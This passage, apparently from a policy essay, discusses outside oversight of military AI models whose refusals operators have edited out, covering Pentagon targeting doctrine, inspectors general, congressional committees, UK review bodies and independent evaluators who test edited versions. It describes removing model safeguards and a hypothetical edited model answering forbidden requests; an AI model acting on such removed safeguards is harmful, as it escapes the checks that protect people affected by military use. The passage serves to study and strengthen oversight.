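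This discussion assumes that a person gives the model an order, which may become less common. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, which foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such a system has no request to refuse, because the software makes the first proposal. The check would have to come between the proposal and the attack, and somebody would need the time and authority to stop the attack. The doctrine says that relying exclusively on AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

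### Oversight from outside

The owner, the lawyers and the reviewers all work for the operator, and most of them ultimately answer to the same minister or secretary. The public can't inspect a classified model, so outside oversight depends on a few people with clearances who have no stake in what they find.

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records and interview staff, and could pick an edited model at random and compare its behaviour with the owner's list. The secretary of defence can block an audit that touches on intelligence or operational plans, but the inspector general then has to inform congressional committees within 30 days. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. The White House memorandum mentions neither inspectors general nor Congress. An agency that keeps a supplier that has repeatedly acted against the policy has to report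 the exception to two of the president's assistants. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue if an agency ignores it.

Members of Congress can hear classified evidence and withhold funding. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. Removing a model's refusals doesn't change the directive, so the committees would not have to be notified. They could ask for a yearly count of the edited versions in service, their users, incidents and suspensions. Even if the figures were classified, members could see whether the number of users had grown from ten to 10,000.

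In Britain, organisations in the ministry send a senior civil servant an annual statement on the ethics of their AI, and Parliament gets its assurance through ministers. A House of Lords committee has also investigated AI in weapons, and the government had to answer its report publicly in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). Such an inquiry can embarrass a ministry but can't order it to change a model. The ministry also publishes the minutes of its ethics advisory panel. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that members discussed how the process for urgent purchases might have to change when AI is involved. The panel could usefully discuss how to handle urgent edits to a model's refusals too.

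Legislators and researchers outside the organisation also need to see the targeting doctrine, because they can hardly judge whether an edited model follows rules they have not read. The Pentagon's revised doctrine is unclassified, but the latest edition open to the public dates from 2018.

Independent evaluators could supply the technical skill that committees and inspectors often lack. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI already test civilian models, and the National Security Agency runs voluntary tests under an executive order of June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI has backed annual independent audits in a letter to California's governor and says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. OpenAI's support doesn't give evaluators access to classified networks, and tests before release can't detect changes an operator later makes to its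 copy.

An evaluator with security clearance would need to choose the versions and write the test requests, because an operator that chose them could present its best-behaved version. The evaluator would also need to report to somebody outside the operator. The full findings could go to the inspector general and the relevant committees, with a short public summary that gives no examples. The summary might say that evaluators tested three of eleven edited versions, that one of them answered 14 of 200 forbidden requests, and that the operator had withdrawn it.
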